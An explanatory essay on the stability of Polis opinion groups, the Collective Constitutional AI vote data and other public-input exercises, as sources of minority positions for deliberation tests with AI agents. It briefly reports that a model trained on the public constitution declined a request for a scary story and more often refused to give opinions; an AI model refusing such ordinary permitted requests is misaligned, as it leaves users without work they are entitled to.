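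The numbers differ because Polis starts each update from the previous update's map, group centres and running choice of K, as votes arrive over days or weeks. This saves computing time and keeps the display from shifting abruptly. But k-means can produce different groups depending on where the centres start, so the final groups depend partly on the order in which the votes came in. The exported data contain only the last state, and Gelauff, who also ran into several bugs in the code, could not meaningfully recover the reported groups from them.

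The random start hardly matters by comparison. Gelauff tried six random starting points for the first map in each of 180 conversations, and the groupings were byte-for-byte identical in 97.8% of cases. This isn't surprising, because the method that finds the map's main line nearly always ends at the same line wherever it begins. A researcher who has only the export lacks the history of updates and can't make up for it by choosing a different random start.

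### At least two groups, whatever people think

Polis divides participants into two to five groups, so its result can never be a single group. Even if Polis allowed one, the silhouette coefficient couldn't score it without a second group for comparison.

Suppose opinions are spread evenly along a line, with no gaps. If k-means cuts the line in the middle, the average silhouette is about 0.63. It is 0.59 with three groups and lower still with four or five, so Polis would report two groups. (The eight people in the earlier example, who did disagree about liberty and the common good, scored 0.72.) A split into two groups is therefore no evidence that a public is divided, and the 74.6% is no evidence that publics usually divide in two.

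The upper limit of five groups may also affect the results, although Gelauff regards the minimum of two as the only limit that does. Twelve of the recomputed conversations ended up with five groups, and some of them might have scored higher with six.

The number of groups also changes the group-aware consensus, a score that Small and colleagues calculate by multiplying the estimated agreement rates of all the groups. A statement with 80% agreement in every group scores 0.64 (0.8²) with two groups and 0.33 (0.8⁵) with five. A project that accepts every statement above a fixed score could therefore accept or reject this one depending on the number of groups, even if the votes were the same.

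### Other people and other votes

No published study appears to have tested how much Polis groups change when different people take part. Small groups are probably the least stable. *Bridging Voting and Deliberation with Algorithms* (Yang and Bachmann, 2025) describes a Taiwanese consultation on AI regulation in which 104 people voted online. The Polis report on what seems to be the same conversation identified five opinion groups, an average of about 21 people per group. Even if these 21 were a random sample and all voted on a statement, a result of 50% would be compatible with 29% to 71% support in the wider population. A few different participants could reverse a group's majority and could also shift the boundaries between groups.

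The share of missing votes varies widely between conversations. Gelauff reports that the median participant voted on 93% of the available statements where organisers offered a short list and approved few additions, but on 15% where the list kept growing. Polis filled in the missing votes with averages. Grossi (2026), in *Computational Challenges in Scaling Democratic Deliberation*, objects that this attributes attitudes to people who never agreed to them, which is awkward for a democratic tool and worse for a source position that is supposed to have real holders. Lindeboom and colleagues report that often up to a third of voters in their Polis datasets responded to only one statement, in many cases their own. The seven-vote rule normally removes these voters before clustering.

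The Computational Democracy Project's *Sparse Matrix* treats missing votes as less of a problem. It says that many participants will not see many of the statements, but that the algorithms can still find patterns. That is true, but an algorithm that always returns at least two groups will find a pattern in any data. Stable groups would also appear if people had seen other statements.

Polis moves people with few votes away from the centre of the map, but this correction doesn't guarantee stable groups. Small and colleagues acknowledge that it can move people too far, because Polis tends to show the most divisive statements first and a few early votes already reveal much of a person's position. They also found a bug that counted rejected statements as if everyone had voted on them, which almost cancelled the correction in heavily moderated conversations.

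### What people could vote on

Organisers write seed statements before voting starts, and different seeds might have divided the same people into different groups. In Gelauff's data, organisers wrote a median of 23 seeds per conversation. Seeds made up a median of 17.6% of the final list of statements, and 77% at most. Participants disagreed in 29.4% of their votes on seeds, against 17.0% of their votes on each other's statements. Statements that nearly everyone accepts do little to separate people on the map, so a seed probably influences the groups more than a participant's statement does.

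Organisers also choose which of the participants' statements to keep. Under strict moderation, nobody sees a statement until the organiser approves it, and under permissive moderation, everyone can see it until the organiser removes it. Across 112 conversations, organisers rejected about 17,000 of the 37,000 statements submitted, or 45%. A few large conversations account for many of these rejections. The median rejection rate was 14% in conversations with a short list and 30% in open-ended ones.

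This doesn't show that organisers suppressed minority positions. Gelauff compared 1,212 rejected statements that had already received at least ten votes with other statements in the same conversations. The rejected statements drew 9.3 percentage points less agreement, mostly because participants passed on them more often, and the increase in disagreement was not statistically significant. This is what we would expect if the rejected statements were unclear or irrelevant. However, the comparison excludes any unwelcome opinions that organisers blocked before anyone could vote on them.

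Near-duplicate statements also affect the map. If participants had submitted the earlier example's statement about admitting uncertainty in four slightly different wordings and voted the same way on each, disagreement over it would account for 54% of the variance instead of 23%. It would outweigh the dispute between liberty and the common good, although nobody's opinion would have changed. Gelauff reports that in initial simulations the clustering changed quite a bit once the software took into account which statements derived from which.

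Polis then decides which statements each participant sees. It draws the next one at random, but with unequal weights. For a statement with $S$ votes, the weight is

$$\left[(1-p)\,(E+1)\,a\,\left(1+8\cdot 2^{-S/5}\right)\right]^2$$

where $a$ is the estimated share of agreement, $p$ is the estimated share of passes, and $E$ is larger for statements that separate people more strongly on the map. The last factor favours new statements. Disagreement has no term of its own, so a statement that people reject loses weight. If 30 people have voted on each of two statements, and everyone agreed with one and disagreed with the other, the first has 961 times the weight of the second when $E$ is the same. That is an extreme case, but the effect is considerable for ordinary minority positions. A statement with 20 agreements and 10 disagreements has about 3.6 times the weight of one with 10 agreements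 and 20 disagreements.

The effect on a minority position's measured share may be modest, because the weights are the same for everyone who hasn't yet voted on a statement. The main drawback is that fewer people vote on unpopular statements, so the share is less precise. The people who do vote on them are probably more persistent than average, since someone who votes on a hundred statements is more likely to reach those with a low chance of being shown.

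Polis didn't use these weights until January 2018, and a bug gave all statements equal weight again from March 2025 to July 2026. The same people voting on the same list could therefore have left different gaps in the vote matrix in 2024 and in 2026. Gelauff suggests using the bug as a natural experiment to measure the weights' effect, but doesn't do so.

Polis also counts a statement's author as agreeing with it, without asking. To see whether this was plausible, Gelauff predicted authors' views from their earlier votes and from how other people's votes on the same statements correlated. A prediction was possible for 6,980 statements, and for 18.5% of these the prediction was that the author disagreed. Some of the predictions must be wrong, and on average authors leaned more towards their own statement than towards the next one they voted on. Still, people may well submit a view they oppose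 to find out what others think of it. The automatic vote matters most for statements that few people saw. If a statement has two agreements and eight disagreements, and one agreement is automatic, removing it reduces support from 20% to 11%.

### Whether the map suits the votes

Grossi also argues that principal component analysis, which produces the map, is not designed for binary data such as Polis votes. The method places people so that as little squared distance as possible is lost, which makes most sense for quantities that vary continuously. Polis votes have only three values, and the software scores a pass as exactly halfway between agreement and disagreement. Grossi's second objection is that k-means minimises the total distance from the centres, so some people may end up far from the centre of their own group, as Dee did in the example.

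Grossi does not test these objections, and studies of ordinary surveys suggest that the choice of method can make little difference. In *A new measure of issue polarization using k-means clustering*, Young, Ackland and colleagues (2026) split survey respondents into two clusters and measured how polarised they were. They got almost the same scores whether they first reduced the answers to three dimensions, reduced them to two, or left them as they were, with correlations of at least 0.995. In *Detect opinion-based groups and reveal polarisation in survey data*, Dinkelberg, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2021) applied three different grouping methods to a US election survey and got consistent results.

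Neither study establishes whether Polis opinion groups are stable. Young and colleagues used 14 questions with at least four answer options each, and Dinkelberg and colleagues dropped everyone who skipped any of their eight questions. An open-ended Polis conversation has far more missing answers, and the answers are coarser. Similar polarisation scores also don't guarantee that the same people are in the same cluster.

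One of Dinkelberg and colleagues' methods first split the respondents into groups of 41 and 2,673. They had decided in advance to divide the larger group again whenever the smaller one was tiny, and this gave them groups of 1,818 and 855 that mostly matched Democrats and Republicans. This rule is sensible for studying polarisation, but someone looking for minority positions might have wanted to study the group of 41.

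Some clustering methods are designed for votes. *Graphical model-based clustering of categorical data* (2026) analyses the voting records of members of the US Congress and finds sub-groups within both parties. The two main Republican sub-groups differed mostly over missile and anti-satellite programmes. The method also estimates how likely each pair of members is to belong to the same group, so researchers can see which members are borderline cases. However, members of Congress vote on most of what comes before them, so it is unclear how well the method would work on a Polis conversation.

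### Useful without being unique

A defender of Polis could accept most of this and reply that a grouping can be useful without being the only possible one. The Computational Democracy Project wants opinion groups to show participants where they stand, what people who think differently tend to believe, and where there is common ground. Several groupings of the same people could do this well. The project's page *Opinion Group* adds that one could even define the groups without an algorithm, by people's responses to a few hand-picked statements.

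The study by Young and colleagues supports this reply. They forced their data into two clusters to measure how far apart two camps were, and they didn't treat the existence of two clusters as a finding. Their conclusion about the distance hardly changed when they tried other settings.

The same standard applies to a survival test. If a researcher claims only that 30% of the people who voted on a statement agreed with it, the grouping is irrelevant. But suppose the researcher gives three of ten agents the profile of a group with 30% of the participants, and reports that two of the three still hold its position after the discussion. If a recomputation splits that group into two, with 20% and 10% of the participants, two of the agents should have had one profile and the third another. Retention, the share holding a position after deliberation divided by the share holding it before, then has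 to be calculated separately for each position, and the original result describes neither. The reply is therefore convincing for a participant who wants an overview, but a survival test needs a position that doesn't depend on which of several reasonable groupings the researcher used.

Defining a minority by its votes on hand-picked statements is a good way around the problem. For example, a researcher can select everyone who agreed that individual liberty should come first and disagreed that the common good should. Anyone with the vote matrix can then find the same people. The disadvantages are that the researcher chooses the statements and that people who did not vote on both are left out.

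### A check before using a group

Researchers who still want to use opinion groups can check them by clustering many random subsets of the participants. No check of this kind on Polis data seems to have been published, and Gelauff found no earlier study of Polis outputs at scale. The tools are available, though. *red dwarf*, an open-source Python package, reruns the standard Polis steps and offers alternative algorithms. Its developers at Polis Community test its map calculation against real Polis output. (In March 2025 they fixed an error that had left out the last participant's votes.)

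The comparison needs a measure of how similar two groupings are. The Rand index is the share of all pairs of people that both groupings treat alike, either by putting them together or by keeping them apart. Its weakness is that two random groupings also agree on many pairs. The adjusted Rand index corrects for this, as *Robust Model-Based Clustering of Voting Records* (2018) explains, so that it equals 1 for identical groupings and averages 0 for random ones:

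$$\text{ARI} = \frac{r - E}{M - E}$$

Here $r$ is the number of pairs that both groupings put in the same group, $E$ is the number expected by chance, and $M$ is the maximum, which the formula takes to be the average of the two groupings' counts of pairs in the same group.

The eight people from the earlier example make 28 pairs. Polis put Gus and Hal in one group and the other six in another, which puts 15 + 1 = 16 pairs together. If a second run moved Dee in with Gus and Hal, the groups would have five and three people, which puts 10 + 3 = 13 pairs together. Both groupings put the same 11 pairs together, the ten among the five who stayed and the one between Gus and Hal. The number expected by chance is 16 × 13 / 28 = 7.43, and the maximum used in the index is (16 + 13) / 2 = 14.5. The adjusted Rand index is therefore (11 − 7.43) / (14.5 − 7.43) = 0.51, although only one person moved. The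 unadjusted index is 0.75.

The check then has six steps.

1. Rebuild the vote matrix from the export. Leave out rejected statements, whose votes are still in the file, as well as questions about the participants themselves and the authors' automatic agreements. Make sure that agreement is +1, because the Polis database stores it as −1. Reversing every vote leaves the groups unchanged, so the mistake would go unnoticed until an agent argued for the opposite of what its group believes.
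2. Cluster all the participants once, with many different starting centres, and keep the best result as the reference. Young and colleagues used 1,000 starts.
3. Draw 80% of the participants at random, cluster them again, and let the software choose the number of groups afresh. Repeat this a few hundred times.
4. Compare each result with the reference for the people who are in both, and average the adjusted Rand index. *Spatial clustering of array CGH features in combination with hierarchical multiple testing* (2010) uses such an average as a measure of stability for genetic data.
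5. Shuffle the votes on each statement among the people who voted on it, and repeat steps 2 to 4. This preserves the support for each statement and all the gaps, but removes any connection between a person's votes. If the real groups are hardly more stable than the shuffled ones, they probably come from the software and the pattern of missing votes.
6. Keep a position only if a group much like the original one reappears in most of the runs and a majority of its members who voted on the position still agree with it. The cut-offs are a matter of judgement, so researchers should set them before they look at the results.

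The same procedure can test how missing votes affect the groups, by deleting a random fifth of the votes, and how the statement pool affects them, by leaving out a fifth of the statements or all the seed statements.

Step 5 matters because a high index can be misleading. *Partitioning Israeli Municipalities into Politically Homogeneous Cantons* (2026) clusters towns by their votes in five elections, and one algorithm gave almost the same result each time, with an index of 0.992. According to the paper, this was because the algorithm relied mainly on a fixed map of neighbouring towns and hardly responded to changes in the votes. With another algorithm, the index was between 0.42 and 0.59.

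Step 6 checks each group separately because large groups dominate the adjusted Rand index. Suppose 100 people form groups of 60, 30 and 10, and in a second run the group of ten disappears, with five people joining each of the others. The adjusted Rand index is still 0.81. The Jaccard index does show the loss, because the closest match to the group of ten shares only 5 people with it, out of 40 in the two groups combined, which gives 0.125. *Bootstrapping estimates of stability for clusters, observations and model selection* describes a method that estimates stability for individual clusters and individual people, which would also show who moves between groups.

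A position that fails the check can still be a source position if the researcher ties it to a single statement and that statement's vote count.

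## What Collective Constitutional AI and the Alignment Assemblies recorded

In the 2023 exercise Collective Constitutional AI, about a thousand Americans voted on rules for a chatbot. The exercise produced 275 statements about AI, each of which can serve as a source position with its own vote count. The organisers published the votes online, as well as the finished constitution. The constitution is much easier to read, but it is the wrong place to look for minority positions because of how the organisers derived it from the votes.

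### Who took part

PureSpectrum, a survey company, recruited 1,002 US adults to match the population by age, gender, income and region. Huang and colleagues relied on the company's demographic data, so they could not balance the sample by race. If the sample had too few Black or Hispanic participants, that could easily skew the share who wanted the AI to prioritise marginalised communities, but probably not the share who wanted it to be polite.

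Huang and colleagues also screened people for familiarity with generative AI. They asked what people had discussed with friends or family in the past month and what news they had read in the past four months, and invited only those who ticked generative AI both times. In pilots without the screen, participants had submitted spam and off-topic remarks. The researchers assumed the screen would not bias the sample much, since 58% of Americans had at least heard of ChatGPT by March 2023.

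That comparison is too generous, because the screen required much more than having heard of ChatGPT. It excluded anyone who used ChatGPT every week but hadn't mentioned it to friends or family that month. People who have never thought about chatbots have no position to lose, but the screen also removed people who had thought about them a little. Anthropic's *Public constitution from the Collective Constitutional AI public input process* (2023) says the organisers sought a "roughly representative" sample, but it is safer to read any share in the data as a share of the adults who were following AI news in 2023.

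### From 1,127 statements to 275

Participants used a modified version of Polis that required them to vote on 30 statements, or on all available statements if there were fewer, before adding their own. Huang and colleagues introduced this rule to reduce duplicates and nonsense, and it probably did. It also meant that someone with an unusual view had to vote on up to 30 other statements before submitting it.

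Participants contributed 1,127 statements, and 275 remained after moderation. CIP removed about three quarters of the statements, compared with 45% in the conversations Gelauff studied. It moderated alone, using criteria it had agreed with Anthropic in advance. It took out statements that were duplicates, nonsense, hateful, irrelevant or too badly phrased to understand, and rewrote others so that it could keep them. For example, it expanded "Never sexually harass" into a full sentence about what the AI should never do to users.

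Most of this is harmless for a survival test, since a duplicate adds no new position. But the organisers also removed statements that were technically infeasible or about the product instead of its values, and some of those were real opinions. Huang and colleagues give the example of a participant who wanted to keep people with a criminal record from using AI. The organisers also rejected a statement that the AI should report illegal activity, because the model had no means of reporting anything. People would surely disagree about both statements, so either could be a good source position, even though they make poor training principles for a chatbot.

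Votes on rejected statements may still exist. Exports from the conversations that Gelauff collected contain 180,944 votes on statements that organisers later rejected, and 89% of these were real votes rather than the agreements that Polis automatically records for authors. A rejected statement's vote count depends on how long it stayed visible. A statement that CIP rejected at once would have only its author's automatic vote, so its text survives but the share of participants who agreed with it is unknown.

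### How many people voted

The published totals are slightly inconsistent. Huang and colleagues report 1,002 participants, 38,252 votes and an average of 34 votes per person, but dividing the votes by the participants gives about 38.

The most likely explanation is that the numbers come from different versions of the data. The paper's figure of the two opinion groups shows 708 people in Group A and 386 in Group B, a total of 1,094, which is 92 more than the whole sample. In their online account of the exercise, Huang and colleagues explain that the figure uses the raw data, before they removed invalid participants and comments. An average that rounds to 34 requires between 1,109 and 1,141 voters. The raw data would contain about that many if it also included a few dozen people who had voted too little for Polis to group them.

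Somebody may instead have used the wrong count, since dividing the votes by 1,127, the number given for statements, gives 33.9. This is easy to check because the public repository has the data before and after cleaning. According to The Computational Democracy Project's *Export*, Polis exports have a row for each participant with the number of votes cast, so adding up that column in each version and dividing by the number of rows gives the average votes per participant.

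The choice of version affects small minorities most. If the 92 extra people clicked the three buttons at random, they would give every statement nearly 3% agreement on their own. That hardly affects a position with 40% support, but 4% support might be mostly noise. Researchers should use the cleaned votes and recalculate the group sizes from them instead of copying 708 and 386.

### A score that can block but not add

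To choose statements for the constitution, the researchers used group-aware consensus, which for a statement $s$ is the product of the estimated agreement rates of the opinion groups $g$:

$$\text{GAC}(s) = \prod_{g} P(\text{agree} \mid g, s)$$

The score runs from 0 to 1. Passing counts against a statement just as disagreeing does, since either way the person hasn't agreed. Suppose there are two groups, one of 800 people and one of 200, and everyone votes on four statements.

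| | Large group agrees | Small group agrees | Everyone | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Popular, but the small group objects | 90% | 20% | 76% | 0.18 |
| Wanted by the small group only | 20% | 95% | 35% | 0.19 |
| Unpopular in both groups | 43% | 43% | 43% | 0.18 |
| Popular in both groups | 84% | 84% | 84% | 0.71 |

The first statement has 760 supporters, but 160 people in the small group are enough to block it. A simple majority vote would have adopted it. Huang and colleagues chose the score partly to prevent such a "tyranny of the majority".

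The second statement has nearly unanimous support in the small group, but its score can't be higher than the agreement rate of the least favourable group, here 20%. The small group can therefore keep a statement out of the constitution but can't put one in. If the first statement says that the AI should do something, the small group gets a constitution that doesn't mention that behaviour, though it may have wanted one that forbids it.

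When rules bind everyone, it is defensible to let minorities veto principles but not add them. However, the finished list then shows almost nothing of what minorities wanted. It leaves out the principles they objected to, without recording who objected or why.

The third statement has the same score as the first even though the two groups don't differ over it, so a low score doesn't prove that the groups disagreed. The common-good and liberty statements may each have failed because one group liked the statement and the other didn't, or because both groups were lukewarm.

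### Where the cut-off came from

The lowest score that got a statement into the constitution was 0.723. The cutoff came from the researchers' effort to make the new constitution comparable with the Standard constitution, which Anthropic had written itself. They counted 95 distinct ideas in the Standard constitution's 58 principles, ranked the public's statements by score, and went down the list until they also had 95 ideas. They explain that keeping the two texts similar in length and density made the training more likely to work, and they acknowledge that there was no true reference point for the threshold.

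To meet the cut-off, two groups that agreed at the same rate each had to reach just over 85%. If one group agreed unanimously, the other still had to reach 72.3%. Each accepted statement therefore had the agreement of at least 72.3% of the voters in each group, and of the grouped voters overall, so agreement with an accepted statement can't be a minority position in this data.

With groups of 708 and 386, a statement that fewer than half of all participants agree with can score at most 0.27, which happens when about 39% of Group A and 71% of Group B support it. This assumes that both groups voted on the statement in proportion to their size. Such a statement would have missed the cut-off by a wide margin even if the Standard constitution had been considerably longer. Researchers can use 0.27 as a filter, since nearly all statements with minority support should score below it. Some majority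 views with little support in one group will also score below 0.27, but researchers can tell them apart by the overall agreement rate.

Statements just below the cut-off, by contrast, often had broad support. The median score was 0.70, so more than half of the 275 statements missed the cut-off, many of them with the support of more than four fifths of the voters. A researcher who treated everything outside the constitution as a minority position would misclassify some views that a large majority held.

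Chance also affected which statements near the cutoff passed. Even if all 38,252 votes went to the 275 remaining statements, each would have received an average of only 139 votes, about 90 from Group A and 49 from Group B. If 85% of the voters in each group agree with a statement, it scores 0.72, with a 95% confidence interval of about 0.62 to 0.83 for its score among all participants. Another few thousand votes would probably have considerably changed which statements narrowly passed or failed, though a position scoring 0.2 would still have failed.

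Huang and colleagues mention that they could have kept every statement and weighted it by its score in training. This would have treated minorities differently, because a statement with a score of 0.19 would have counted about a quarter as much as one at the cut-off instead of being excluded.

### What the cut-off removed

The researchers wrote 21 seed statements and labelled eight of them beforehand as potentially controversial. They guessed correctly where people would disagree, and the procedure filtered out nearly all of these statements. Seven of the eight have no close counterpart in the constitution. A broader principle about misinformation and violence covers much of the eighth, which says that the AI should never endorse conspiracy theories. Of the other thirteen seed statements, nine appear in the constitution in much the same words.

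The published material names several statements that didn't make it, and they differ in how useful they would be to a survival test.

| Left out of the constitution | Written by | As a source position |
|---|---|---|
| The common good should come before individual preferences or rights | Researchers | Good: a clear choice, with a rival statement |
| Personal responsibility and individual liberty should come before collective welfare | Researchers | Good, for the same reason |
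| AI should not be trained on the principles of diversity, equity and inclusion | A participant | Good: specific, and many people would argue the other side |
| AI should address historical injustices and systemic biases | Researchers | Good, once its share is known |
| AI should protect free speech even when content may be harmful | Researchers | Good, once its share is known |
| AI should not give advice | A participant | Weak: it could mean medical advice or any advice |
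| AI should have emotion | A participant | Weak: a wish about technology more than a rule |
| AI should be an ordained minister | A participant | Poor: possibly a joke |

Huang and colleagues say that all four participants' statements were excluded because overall agreement with them was low. They give no reason for excluding the seeds about injustice and free speech, although a score below the cut-off is by far the most likely reason. Either seed might still have had majority support, so the votes are needed to tell whether the minority agreed or disagreed with it.

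The researchers wrote most of the promising candidates themselves, as seed statements. They argue that the seeds probably didn't change the final result much, since only the first few voters were more likely to see them and participants added so many statements of their own. That may be right for the constitution, but the argument doesn't apply to minority positions. If the researchers had stopped at nineteen seeds and left out the last two, about liberty and the common good, this dispute might never have come to a vote.

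### Why the constitution can't stand in for the votes

A few minority positions don't appear in the accepted principles, because a statement could be accepted even if up to 27.7% of the voters in a group disagreed with it or passed on it. One principle is to choose the least scary response. The model trained on these principles declined a request for a very scary story about death, while the model trained on Anthropic's own constitution started telling one. Some participants presumably thought it was acceptable for a chatbot to frighten people who ask for it, but their position appears in the data only as votes against a popular statement.

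The constitution isn't even a reliable record of majority positions, because the organisers merged similar statements before turning them into principles. One principle combines three statements that participants had submitted separately, about encouraging the common good, inspiring robust peaceful dialogue and helping communities flourish together. Nobody voted on the combination, so it has no agreement rate, and it doesn't show whether someone liked dialogue but distrusted talk of the common good. Merging also makes it harder to trace a principle back to its votes. In the paper's table of merged statements, the row for a principle about accepting all kinds of people repeats two statements about asking users for clarification, apparently by mistake.

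The model trained on the public's constitution would be an even worse source of dissenting views. Huang and colleagues compared its answers to survey questions with those of Americans from very conservative to very liberal. It matched each group 2 to 3 percentage points less closely than the model trained on Anthropic's constitution. They think this is because it refused to give an opinion more often.

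A test should therefore take its positions from the raw votes and the rejected statements. Gelauff lists the files a Polis export can contain, and two are enough to start with. One has a row for each statement, with its text, moderation status and counts of agree, disagree and pass votes. The other is the vote matrix, which includes each participant's opinion group. A researcher can sort the statements by agreement, discard those with few votes, and keep those with substantial shares of both agree and disagree votes. The vote matrix then shows whether a statement's supporters came from one group or both.

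### Whether anything was contested

All this effort would be pointless if the participants had agreed about everything, and Huang and colleagues come fairly close to saying that they did. They measured disagreement with a polarization index:

$$\text{PI} = 1 - \left| \frac{n_{\text{agree}}}{n_{\text{total}}} - \frac{n_{\text{disagree}}}{n_{\text{total}}} \right|$$

It is close to 0 if nearly everyone votes the same way and 1 if agreement and disagreement are equal. The median over all statements was 0.25. An adjusted version, multiplied by the share of votes that weren't passes, had a median of 0.23. These values fit a typical statement on which about 84% of voters agree, 8% disagree and 8% pass. If both groups voted alike, such a statement would score 0.70 on group-aware consensus, which is the median the researchers found. They conclude that public participation in AI development could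 transcend partisan divides.

The numbers are probably right, but they only weakly support that conclusion, because the median depends on which statements are on the list. Participants wrote that the AI should be honest, kind, respectful, friendly and reliable, and fifty more statements like these would lower the median further without making anyone agree more. Hardly anybody opposes honesty. People start to disagree when a statement requires them to give something up, as the common-good and liberty statements did, and few statements on the list were like that. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that people may agree on a high-level principle and disagree about how to apply it.

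High agreement is also what Polis usually produces. Gelauff found that 81.7% of statements with at least ten votes drew more agreement than disagreement, in conversations on all sorts of subjects. Against that background, the consensus about chatbots looks ordinary. (The two opinion groups are no evidence of the opposite, since Polis can't report fewer than two.)

Half of the statements have an index above 0.25, and the median doesn't show how high the most divisive ones go. Some may be much higher, since a statement with 60% agreeing and 40% disagreeing has an index of 0.8, and a 70% to 30% split gives 0.6. The lowest group-aware consensus was 0.04, which means that in at least one group, at most 20% agreed with the statement. But a statement that almost everyone rejects also gets a low score, and the few who agree with it may be joking or confused.

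This data contains contested minority positions, but probably not many. The exercise can supply a handful of source positions on how an AI should rank competing values, but not hundreds, and a test that drew statements at random would mostly get platitudes. On the typical statement, only about 8% of voters dissented, or 11 people out of 139. That is enough to show that some people hold the minority position, but too few to say much about them.

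### Other Alignment Assemblies

CIP presented the constitution as one of several methods it was experimenting with, only some of which can produce a minority position.

In 2023, CIP and OpenAI asked about a thousand US adults what mattered most for making AI safe for the public. They used All Our Ideas, a tool that shows people two statements and lets them pick one or add another. It ranks each statement by its estimated chance of being picked over a randomly chosen alternative. This is a sensible way to set priorities but a poor way to find minority positions, because picking one statement doesn't mean opposing the other. A statement could come last even if every participant supports it. Collective Constitutional AI nearly had the same limitation, because Huang and colleagues built a prototype with All Our Ideas and abandoned it at the last minute.

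Taiwan's Ministry of Digital Affairs, a partner in the Alignment Assemblies, held an online assembly in March 2024 on using AI to protect information integrity. It recruited about 450 people through random text messages. They discussed proposals in small groups and answered the same questions before and after, which makes the event much closer to a deliberative poll than to Polis.

vTaiwan, the volunteer community that organised the earlier consultation about Uber, used Polis for its own consultation on AI regulation, the one with 104 online voters and five opinion groups. As *Bridging Voting and Deliberation with Algorithms* describes, participants then met to discuss the five statements that had divided the online voters most. On whether AI companies should disclose their algorithms and data, 53.1% of them changed their answer. On whether the market should deal with AI's effects on industry,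 30.0% did. Those are large shifts, but they count changes in every direction, so they don't show how many holders of the minority position gave it up. For that, one needs the answers of each person before and after.

CIP's Global Dialogues are surveys that began in 2024, with about a thousand people from dozens of countries in each round. They run on Remesh, where participants answer open questions and vote on each other's answers. An answer can be several sentences long, so the dialogues come closer than Polis to recording people's reasons. CIP publishes the data by participant. Its reports break the results down by country, age or religion, but don't form opinion groups from the votes. They therefore show how demographic groups differ, but may miss a minority whose members are spread across all of them. Remesh also estimates how people would have voted on answers they never saw, and a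 researcher counting votes should exclude these estimates.

*Collective alignment* describes a comparable exercise that OpenAI ran in 2025. More than a thousand people from several countries ranked alternative chatbot answers to prompts on which values differ, and explained their choices. OpenAI compared the rankings with its Model Spec, the document that sets out how its models should behave, and released the individual responses. Unlike votes, the responses include people's reasons. However, anyone using them has to infer a participant's stance on a general question from the rankings and explanations, and because each prompt went to only some of the participants, the share who hold that stance is hard to estimate.

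| | Method | Sample | Individual responses public | Opinion groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collective Constitutional AI, 2023 | Votes on statements (Polis) | 1,002 US adults who followed AI news | Yes | Two |
| AI risks, with OpenAI, 2023 | Choices between pairs of statements | About 1,000 US adults | Unclear | None |
| vTaiwan on AI regulation | Polis, then a meeting | 104 online voters | Unclear for the meeting | Five |
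| Taiwan's assembly on information integrity, 2024 | Small-group discussion, surveys before and after | About 450 people | Unclear | None |
| Global Dialogues, since 2024 | Open answers and votes on them (Remesh) | About 1,000 per round, many countries | Yes | None, but results by demographic group |
| OpenAI on its Model Spec, 2025 | Rankings of chatbot answers, with reasons | More than 1,000 people, several countries | Yes | None |

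Collective Constitutional AI is the easiest of these sources to use for a test that needs a definite stance and a count of who accepts and rejects it. The Global Dialogues are better if the agents also need arguments for the stance, or if the question is about people outside the United States.

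## Whether the participants represent the population

The votes in Collective Constitutional AI show how many participants accepted a position, but not how many Americans would. One sincere voter is enough to show that somebody wants chatbots to put individual liberty first. But to claim that most Americans disagree, or that 20% of them agree, a researcher has to infer the views of millions of people who didn't vote.

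### Three claims about a position

The weakest claim is that a position exists, meaning that real people hold it, and this is true however those people came to take part. But if nobody expressed a position, that doesn't show that nobody holds it, because many people who hold it may not have taken part.

A stronger claim is that the position is a minority position. Counting the votes is enough to show this for the people who voted on a statement. Extending the claim to a country's residents requires voters who resemble them closely enough that the same side has the majority in both groups. The most demanding claim is that a given share of the population holds the position, since even a small difference between voters and residents can change that share.

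Researchers need an accurate estimate of the share of the public that holds a position if they use it to set the number of agents, for example by giving the position to two of ten agents because 20% of the public holds it. Testing whether four agents can talk a fifth agent out of a dissenting view only requires a view with real supporters and opponents.

### How people come to take part

Anyone who hears about an exercise with an open link can choose to take part. For a quota sample, a company recruits fixed numbers of people by traits such as age, gender and region, as in Collective Constitutional AI. For a random sample, as in deliberative polls, the organisers choose whom to invite by lot, so everyone has a known chance of being invited.

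| | The position exists | It is a minority position in the population | It has a given share of the population |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open link | Yes | Only if the vote is very lopsided | No |
| Quota sample | Yes | Usually, unless the vote is close | Roughly, with an error of unknown size |
| Random sample | Yes | Yes, unless the vote is close or many people decline | Yes, within a margin of error, unless many people decline |

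A margin of error measures how far a random sample is likely to differ from the population by chance. It means little for a group of volunteers, because nobody knows how likely each resident was to take part.

### How 20% becomes a majority

Suppose that a share $p$ of the population holds a view, and that these people are $k$ times as likely to take part as everyone else. Their share among the participants is then

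$$\frac{kp}{kp + 1 - p}$$

If 20,000 people in a city of 100,000 hold a view, and 5% of them take part but only 1% of the others do, the participants will include 1,000 supporters and 800 others. The view will have 56% support among participants, 36 points more than its 20% support in the city. A random sample of 1,800 people would have a margin of error of 2.3 points. Ten times as many volunteers would still give 56% if supporters were still five times as likely to take part.

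A view held by 20% of the population becomes the view of a majority of participants if its supporters are more than four times as likely to take part as everyone else. Such a ratio is quite possible when turnout is very low. *Opinion Change or Differential Turnout* (Gelauff and Goel, 2024) cites an average turnout of 2.6% across 39 North American elections in which residents voted on how to spend public money. At that turnout, a ratio of five would mean that 7.2% of supporters and 1.4% of everyone else took part.

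The other 80% of the city made up 44% of the participants. A researcher looking for minority positions would therefore choose this majority's position, and in a survival test with ten agents, four would hold it instead of eight.

The same arithmetic shows when results from an open link can still support a claim about the population. If a position has 5% support among volunteers, it can only be a majority view in the population if its opponents were more than 19 times as likely to take part as its supporters. At 40% support, they need only have been more than 1.5 times as likely. Researchers can therefore be fairly confident that a position with very little support among volunteers is a minority position in the population, even if they can't say whether 3% or 10% of the public holds it.

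### What weighting can correct

Weighting counts some participants more than others so that the sample matches the population. In the next example, 20% of the city again holds the view, and supporters are five times as likely to take part as non-supporters of the same age. Younger people are also four times as likely to take part as older people with the same opinion.

| | Residents | Residents who hold the view | Participants | Participants who hold the view |
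|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 40 | 50,000 | 15,000 (30%) | 2,200 | 1,500 (68%) |
| 40 and over | 50,000 | 5,000 (10%) | 350 | 125 (36%) |
| Everyone | 100,000 | 20,000 (20%) | 2,550 | 1,625 (64%) |

Each age group makes up half the city, so weighting by age gives the average of 68% and 36%, which is 52%. This corrects for having too many young participants, but not for having too many supporters within each age group. If only age had affected who took part, the unweighted result would have been 26%, and weighting would have reduced it to exactly 20%.

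Quotas have the same limitation, since a company can only set them for traits it has measured. But if people join the company's panel before they know what a survey is about, supporters have less opportunity to select themselves than they do with an open link. Collective Constitutional AI lost part of this advantage by screening for familiarity with AI. Weighting by something closely related to the opinion, such as how people voted in the last election, also helps, but only if the researcher asked about it.

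### Opinion and turnout in Austin

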